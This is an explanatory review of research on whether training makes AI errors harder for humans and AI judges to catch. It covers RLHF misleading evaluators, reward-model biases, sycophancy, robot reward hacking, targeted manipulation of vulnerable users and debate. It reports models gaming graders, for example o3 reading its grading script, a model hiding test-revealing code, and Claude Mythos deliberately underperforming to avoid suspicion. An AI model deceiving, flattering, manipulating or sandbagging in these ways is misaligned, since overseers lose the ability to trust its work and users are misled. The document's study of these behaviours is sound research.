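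People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. For the coding task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had dropped another ten candidates from each group after a trial, for reasons such as blind agreement with the model, carelessness or cheating.

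The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. In coding, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Each experiment covered 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

### What the evaluators missed

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | False positive rate, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
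|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Coding | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both times, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the rise.

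In coding, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work. In the task-specific reading experiment, wrong verdicts rose much more than approval did. If correctness again stayed the same, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and about five fewer right ones per hundred answers. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

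Most evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the original model's, so a few gullible people could not have produced these results. The share was 71% and 76% in the two reading experiments and 90% in coding, although the coding result was barely significant (p = 0.049) with only ten evaluators. Evaluators also kept trying. In coding, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

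Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels, then had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The model's arguments for its reading-comprehension answers were generally unconvincing, because training hadn't rewarded it for arguing well, and many evaluators chose "unsure". In coding, people's confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. How much harder reinforcement learning makes errors to catch therefore depends on the reward.

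### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model gave made-up evidence, but the original's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. For a question about what redirecting funds to open-access journals could do, both gave the wrong answer, that it would increase publishers' funds. The original model's argument was general, while the trained model's included what looked like quotations from the passage, with many figures about economic benefits in Britain and Australia. An evaluator agreed with the trained model's answer because of the "statement and statistics".

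The trained model also contradicted itself less. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, the arguments usually supported the same answer throughout, and their logical gaps were harder to notice.

In coding, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also less likely to contain the errors evaluators looked for first, such as a crash from reading past the end of a list. In one case, the evaluator approved the trained model's program even though it passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The original model had put its main logic in a separate function, where the mistake was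 easy to find, but the trained model had used nested loops and conditions with no separate functions.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people would write. A simpler explanation is that simple tests resemble one another, so a model that has learned to write programs that pass two of them will tend to write programs that pass others. If a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing any given simple test, it will pass three in a row about one time in eight. If training raises that chance to 90%, it will pass all three 73% of the time, even if the model has learned nothing about the people writing the tests.

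The researchers also tried to detect the coding model's errors with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. Earlier researchers had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. They compared the model's activations on text denying that it was a helpful AI with those on text affirming it, and used the difference as a detector. Given one flawed program and one sound one, that probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time.

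Wen and colleagues made the probe more powerful and tried many settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The sleeper agent had two modes of behaviour, so the probe had a difference to detect. A model that has learned to write plausible programs may process its mistakes in much the same way as its successes, because it can't tell them apart. The probe's failure is consistent with that explanation, but the model could instead have represented its errors in a form this probe missed.

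### The stories the reward model never saw

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work, so they first reran the reading experiment with the general reward. As before, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time. This made them suspicious, and they found two serious problems in the code.

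The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's reply, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions lacked the facts needed to answer the question.

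The reading model was therefore guessing between two answers. The critics estimate that it was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after. Because its chance of being right was stuck near one half in the approval formula, training could increase approval only by making the arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model had clearer instructions for judging. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

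To find out which change mattered, the critics kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the information missing. This conflicts with the critics' claim in their summary that the missing information was "entirely" responsible for the original model's exploitation of its reward. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the critics didn't test these separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or somewhat more realistic prompts.

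However, falling accuracy is a poor sign of exploitation in a model that is already guessing. Wen and colleagues were mainly concerned with approval that rises while correctness stays flat. If the reward rose in the critics' partly corrected run while the model kept guessing, that run would show this pattern too.

The critics did not repeat the human judging, the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, or the coding training. They had an academic budget, and each of their runs used eight powerful graphics processors for about three days. Without human judging, they don't know how often people would have accepted the corrected model's wrong answers. The model made far fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could have been easier or harder to catch.

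A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward to simulate weak supervision, but did not intend the model to deceive people and never prompted it to do so or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the story because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes. They add that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this.

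The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair, since the study's own evaluators had only three minutes, but a hurried rater can still look up a quotation, which benefits an honest model. In the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who lacked the story had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The reward model had neither the story nor such a tool, so it could not favour a real quotation over an invented one.

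The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which says that the misleading behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and contrasts this with other studies that used rewards designed to be exploited. A reader commenting on the critique notes that later papers took the set-up to be natural. A table in the paper leaves the story out of the inputs for both the reward model and the trained model, but the trained model did see part of it, so readers could hardly have spotted that the reward model did not.

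The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training. But the reading results come from a setup where the model couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where correct answers usually earn at least some reward. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, and accept that training on users' own ratings has misled people in real products.

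The coding experiment holds up better against the criticism. Its reward depended partly on whether programs worked, and a program that passed every test would always have earned it. The experiment's code was still flawed, because it cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect.

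### Why did the code become less readable?

Wen and colleagues measured readability by counting helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers divide their work, and by calculating cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Every "if" adds a path, and *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) explains that more paths make a function harder to follow and to test. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher complexity. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass.

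The reward came from two automatic tests, not from people, so a clear program and a tangled one earned the same reward if both passed. The loss of readability must therefore have been a by-product of something else. If people had been rewarding the programs, it would look like training toward work that is hard to judge.

Chandna and colleagues suggest the length limit as one cause. A program cut off at 384 tokens will usually fail its tests, so shorter programs had an advantage, and leaving out helper functions saves space. Leaving them out could also raise the complexity score. Suppose a program has three functions with two decisions each, which gives each function three paths. If the model writes the same steps as one function, it has six decisions and seven paths. The program behaves the same, but its complexity per function has more than doubled. The two signs of poor readability could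 therefore reflect a single change.

The shortened problem descriptions may also have contributed, because a model given only part of a problem has reason to add branches for cases the missing text might cover.

Another possible explanation is that the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which may take only a string of special cases rather than a general method. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, warns that special-cased code can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain. Such code would have many branches and fail on harder inputs, much like the programs that fooled the evaluators.

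The model's code could also have become less readable even if training did not favor unreadable code. The model first learned by imitating programs written by people, who had reasons to keep their code tidy. Later training rewarded only test results and did nothing to keep the code readable.

The model trained on the gold labels, whose reward required passing all the tests, misled people much less. If it worked under the same length limit, the limit alone can't explain why people were fooled. In that case, either its programs were more readable, or dense code does little harm unless the model has also learned to pass only simple tests. Readability scores for that model would help decide between these explanations, but Wen and colleagues report them only for the models before and after training on the two-test reward.

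Evaluators in the experiment did have more trouble finding mistakes in tangled programs. If their verdicts had been the reward, a tangled wrong program would probably have received a higher reward than a clear wrong one. Over many rounds of training, that could teach a model to write unreadable code. Testing for this would require training a model on people's verdicts on code, either directly or through a reward model trained on them.

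Other rewards push models toward simpler code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes models trained only on scores from programs that check code for faults. The models exploited these checkers by drifting toward short or even empty code, since an empty program contains no security flaws.

### Later tests with AI judges

Several newer experiments use the same basic design as Wen and colleagues' study, but with AI judges instead of people. They avoid the problem of the missing story because they use mathematics questions, which contain everything needed to answer them.

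In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, small models answered school mathematics problems and were rewarded when another language model judged their answers correct. The experiment used multiple pairs of models and judges. Each judge's acceptance threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Model size | Judge size | Accuracy, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
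|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |

Even the best of these judges came to accept about half of the wrong answers. When the larger model was rewarded directly for correct answers, its accuracy rose by about five points, so it had been capable of improving. The smaller model made no clear gain even with this direct reward, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge can't be attributed to the judge.

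When Zhou trained small models on their own verdicts about mathematics problems, outside judges also accepted a larger share of the models' wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after, while a Gemma judge accepted 76% and 92%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the models judged their own answers about as accurately as before.

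Larger models also learn to exploit an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model's accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the reward was for correct answers instead, accuracy reached 77%.

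That model's tricks included declaring the problem flawed, using authoritative language and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such comments. The judge's own assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would notice fake approval written into a solution, so this experiment is better evidence of the weaknesses of AI judges than of errors that people can't catch. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes subtler effects of RLHF, which raised evaluators' satisfaction but also made several kinds of misleading language more common.

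In the mathematics experiments with small models, the errors became more acceptable to judges but not more complicated. After training, the wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. In one of the pairings in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, and those that didn't averaged 183. In the paper's example of an answer that fooled the strongest judge, the model had to find how many pictures three children drew altogether. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

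## Do models learn the weak points of those who rate them?

Even a simple wrong answer can win approval, for example by being long, sounding certain or agreeing with the person who asked. A model can learn these habits without any information about its judge. Some models also adapt to a particular judge, and a few recent ones have searched for the code that grades them.

### Features that raise ratings

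In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model was trained on human judgments of which answers were helpful and harmless, yet its scores for 4,000 answers rose strongly with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as other features that can earn undeserved reward.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such faults survive in five reward models, four of them close to the best available. Each school mathematics question in the test had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding should not change how often a model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. The oldest model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually preferred the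 correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one, because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length. An agent trained on these models' scores would gain by writing shorter answers.

To test for a bias toward certainty, Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An agent that doesn't know the answer can therefore get a higher score from these models by sounding certain.

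The test for agreement used only questions that each reward model got right when nobody suggested an answer. The researchers then added a wrong suggestion from the user and counted how often the model switched to it. The best of the five models switched 24% of the time, and the worst switched 63% of the time. The difficulty of the questions can't explain these mistakes, because each model had already picked the right answers to the same questions.

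Some of these preferences are easy to remove. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and Fein and colleagues looked for the direction in which those numbers shift when an answer gets longer or more hesitant. Subtracting that part of the representation reduced the length and certainty biases and barely changed the models' overall accuracy. The same method failed for agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other trade-offs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push an agent toward others that tend to occur with it, and lists flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length.

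Fein and colleagues call agreement a "high-complexity" bias, meaning that it is hard to isolate inside the reward model. They did not measure how hard the answers were to judge, and they did not train an agent. Their results show that a reward model's errors are predictable enough for selection to favour them. Whether an agent would learn them depends on how often it already produces the features the reward model favours.

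At least one widely used product learned to please its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The newsletter *Reinforcement Learning 101* says the updated model endorsed wrong answers, sided with users regardless of the facts and opened its replies with flattery. OpenAI later said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

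The flattery was learned, since the behaviour changed with the training. The update contained several changes at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the ratings contributed. The case is poor evidence that models drift toward behaviour that is hard to judge, because flattery is easy to recognise and users complained about it within days. Each person who gave a pleasant reply a thumbs-up had judged a single conversation, and the fault was much more obvious across many.

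### Persuasion by weight of facts

A reply full of factual claims is harder to check than a compliment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the opinions of almost 77,000 adults in Britain on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far opinions moved.

They deliberately made some of the models more persuasive. One method was to train a model on conversations that had persuaded people. Another was to have the chatbot write several replies at each turn and send the one that a reward model, trained to predict persuasiveness, scored highest. Training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect.

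The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims in their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The number of claims in a conversation is a rough measure of how much work it would take to check, but it doesn't measure error. Political opinions have no correct label, so a false positive rate couldn't be calculated, and true facts persuade people too. The listeners might have been just as impressed by twenty claims if they had had time to look up every one.

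Sending the most persuasive of several replies is a clear case of selection, and here the replies also became less accurate. But the training rewarded these models for changing minds. A developer who uses RLHF wants good answers and gets persuasion only as a side effect, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so the size of the effect in Britain is weak evidence about ordinary training.

### The right action on the wrong object

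An agent can also get better at its task and at fooling its judge in the same training run. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge was Robometer, a reward model that uses eight camera images and the instruction to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, giving the researchers a gold label.

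Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and opened the drawer above instead.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

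The success rate after training with Robometer looked satisfactory, but the share of the robot's failures that were of the kind Robometer mistook for success rose from about 17% to about 34%. The same thing happened on a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot accomplished little, which made them easy to tell from successes. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

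Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards an agent but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts, so the remaining failures, which achieved nothing, averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures would become less common. When the push from training is weak, a wrong outcome can become more common even if it scores below the right one, as long as it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace.

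When training pushes harder for high scores, the highest scores matter most. In a version of the experiment where the agent could choose only among 24 fixed movement patterns, one training method concentrated on the top-scoring patterns. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. At the start, the robot chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube only when that cube was in the higher-scoring position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was there, and fell from 18% to zero when the researchers swapped the cubes.

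The stacking result is strong evidence that the robot learned a tendency, but it gives no sign that the robot was aiming for Robometer's mistakes. The researchers could predict the result from the untrained robot's attempts and the scores those attempts received, without assuming the robot knew anything about Robometer. The robot had learned to reach for one position, which was right or wrong depending on which cube was there.

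The main experiments did not measure complexity either. Opening the upper drawer is no more complicated than opening the middle one, and a person would immediately notice if the wrong one was opened. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It apparently recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. Wrong-drawer attempts were hard to judge only because of this flaw in Robometer.

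The rule about average scores also applies to features that a judge neither likes nor notices. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions and is rewarded only for their quality. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait and varied how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait spread when better actions tended to have it and declined when worse ones did. It could not spread if no action had it.

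Training could make a model's answers more complex even if the judge never made a mistake. Suppose a model solves hard problems with either long or short derivations, and the long ones are correct 60% of the time and the short ones 40%. Training on the judge's correct verdicts will make long derivations more common, so the answers will become harder to follow. A rise in complexity is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless the judge's error rate also rises.

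### Different treatment for different raters

Robometer had the same blind spot in every attempt, but human raters differ. A reply that charms one person may annoy another, so a model could get higher ratings by working out who it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

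A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 60% of all users give a thumbs-up to honest replies, while 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the others give a thumbs-up to manipulative ones.

| The model manipulates | Share of replies that earn a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| nobody | 60.0% |
| everybody | 11.6% |
| only the vulnerable 2% | 60.6% |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower the overall rating, so training would eliminate it. Manipulating only vulnerable users raises the overall rating by only 0.6 points, but it adds 30 points in the conversations where it happens, and training adjusts the model based on those conversations. A developer who tested the finished model on 50 random users would have more than a one-in-three chance of encountering no vulnerable users.

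This comes closer to targeting a judge's weak points than anything the robot did, because the models chose their replies based on signs of how the judge would react. But it doesn't show that they understood the signs. Trial and error can teach a model to flatter people who mention loneliness, for example, just as it taught the robot to reach for one position. A stricter test would give a trained model new information about which users are easy to fool, without further ratings, and check whether it immediately changed which users it targeted.

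The researchers simulated the users and chose to include vulnerable ones, so the study doesn't establish how many real people would reward manipulation. The result didn't require complexity. Vulnerable users were weak judges of manipulative replies in particular, and the models learned to send those replies to the users who would approve of them.

### What models believe about their graders

Højmark and colleagues ran something like that stricter test by changing what a model believed without changing its rewards. In their main result, a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader valued finishing the task. The strength of that result depends on how they taught the model this belief.

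Telling the model in its instructions what the grader liked would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The researchers therefore trained it on invented documents:

1. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of computer code.
2. A language model extracted the separate facts from the description.
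3. It then expanded these facts into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news stories and academic papers.
4. The researchers trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as if they were ordinary reading matter.

The documents described what the grader rewarded and never how AI models responded to it, so the model could not simply copy an example.

The method failed in early trials that used one authority at a time. A model that had learned to follow the preferences of OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues solved this by always using two authorities with conflicting preferences, and swapping those preferences for a second copy of the model. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in the direction of the grader's supposed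 preferences, and following users' preferences can't explain that difference.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, the users or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's authority.

They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of its training, using three matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaging the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The models' preference for the grader over users, leadership or the law tended to grow over training. Their preferences between two authorities other than the grader changed little, so the later models had not merely become more responsive to documents in general. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. Versions of it that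 other people had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

The promise-breaking figures need careful reading because the late o3 version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore hardly changed its rate, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty lowered it to 9%. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, probably because both contained so much about honesty. Some models also recognised the situation as a test, and one wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

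The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 was a natural choice because its developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but this was one person's course project. The o3 result may depend on the amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks or something else about that model.

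Even where the effect holds, it concerns the grader's preferences rather than its mistakes. The two styles of quotation mark are equally hard to judge, so the experiment can't show whether a model prefers work that is hard to judge.

Højmark and colleagues also review the behaviour of individual models, which gives more direct signs of interest in a grader's weak points. Versions of o3 sometimes searched for the program that would grade them and read it. They did this or something similar in up to a third of attempts on tests built to reveal such behaviour. In one selected example, a model found that a hidden grading script checked the code for a certain pattern, and inserted that pattern, which had nothing to do with the task. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its early submissions the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. A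 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

All of these cases count as aiming in the full sense, because each model obtained or used information about how its judge worked and chose its output accordingly. The Mythos case also involved a guess about what would make a person suspicious. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

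Højmark and colleagues summarize more systematic work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. Researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that it represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other training tasks, and that this difference grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. A model would need this kind of knowledge about tasks to aim for its grader's weak points. But Højmark and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the model preferred tasks that were easy to cheat on when it had a choice, and even a simple task can be easy to cheat on if its tests are careless.

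### Does varied training teach models to think about the judge?

If models do learn to think about their judges, the variety of their training may matter more than the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

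Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them go to one task, the model can perfect a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick for any one task can improve through only ten attempts, while a general habit, such as predicting what the grader will check, can improve through all 1,000. The general habit may therefore overtake the task-specific tricks, even if it is rare and clumsy at first.

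*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, works through a similar idea in a toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own level of skill. The kind that currently earns more reward becomes more frequent, and the kind the model uses more often improves faster. Practice on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

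With a single task, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it works better from the start and the alternative doesn't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster. Practice adds up across tasks, so with enough of them, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the skills specific to each task. The rarer it is at first, the more tasks this takes.

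The model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". The post treats the result as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on small language models in which researchers could measure skill and transfer separately.

One commenter objected that the toy model ignores how much training a skill takes to learn. An agent that thinks about its grader must still be able to do the task, and if the thinking adds little to that ability, there is no reason for training to produce it. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over very well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. More varied training should strengthen any skill that carries over, including ones that developers want.

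A model benefits most from thinking about its grader when something other than honest work would score higher. A reliable grader checks what the task requires, so the model gains nothing by considering the grader separately. The forecast about variety therefore depends on how many tasks have graders that are easy to fool. If few do, a model could learn to consider its grader and still have little practice at exploiting one.

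## Can debate between AIs expose errors hidden in complex arguments?

A judge who can't check a long piece of work may still be able to settle a small dispute about part of it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called debate that relies on this. Two AIs argue in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the better strategy.

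Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI reviews it, and each exchange narrows the dispute:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author works through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
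3. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library of ready-made code.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

If each round of debate halves the part of an argument in dispute, the debaters can narrow a million steps to one in 20 rounds. In theory, two perfect debaters could lead a judge to the right answer on problems whose full solutions would take far too long to read. But real debaters, unlike perfect ones, may not always know which half contains the error.

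### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people played all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often careless. The researchers then accepted only people who got all five reasoning questions right but missed at least one easy physics question, so that the debates would still be hard for them to judge.

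Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Each debater had to state separate claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. If a debater used an unclear word, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that point. This made it hard for the debater to change the word's meaning later.

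Even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was flawed, even though neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know the claim is false. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Of these 1,000 claims, 999 are true. The honest debater can't tell which one is false, because doing so reliably would amount to factoring the number, and no known method does that efficiently for numbers of this kind.

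If the judge examines one of the 1,000 ranges at random, the judge will find the lie once in 1,000 tries, so an AI trained this way would win 999 debates out of 1,000 by lying. These odds assume that the judge can search a whole range. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, and reaching single numbers would take about 100 rounds of splitting into 1,000 parts. After only two rounds, a random path leads to the false claim once in a million tries.

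Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so failing to point to the factor proves nothing. The arguments about physics had no similar flaw that the honest debater could point out. To build such an argument, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends both assertions in the same way.

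In formal logic, the recipe always leaves exactly one false claim. A debater defending a false answer F picks a statement A whose truth nobody in the debate knows, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true. If A is true, the first is true and the second is false. Splitting every claim again in the same way gives 1,024 claims after ten rounds, and only one of them is false.

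An honest argument can look much like one with a hidden error. Two honest arguments about the physics problems had already grown to 20 or 30 steps, with large parts still to be filled in. If 30 steps all have to hold and the judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater says an error is very unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge who could check all the steps would not need a debate, since each side could write out its whole proof.

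Barnes and Christiano give examples of such arguments but no win rates, so it is unclear how often they decided a debate. People also built these arguments deliberately. An AI could learn to make them in training without any plan to do so, if arguments with unfindable flaws win more often.

### Running out the judge's patience

A dishonest debater can sometimes win by saying only true things, if each one takes longer to answer than to say. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove this in a simple model where the world is a long list of facts and the debaters take turns revealing them. They never lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and punish the liar. The judge updates beliefs correctly after each fact but hears only a fixed number, N, from each side.

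Suppose the question is whether a medicine is safe, and it is. The dishonest debater reveals that one batch got too warm. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal that the manufacturer destroyed that batch. In the mathematical version, the judge expects neither the problem nor its solution because both are so unlikely, but learning of the problem alone lowers the judge's estimate to zero. If a full answer takes three facts, revealed one per turn, and each side has 12 turns, the honest debater can answer four such objections but not a fifth.

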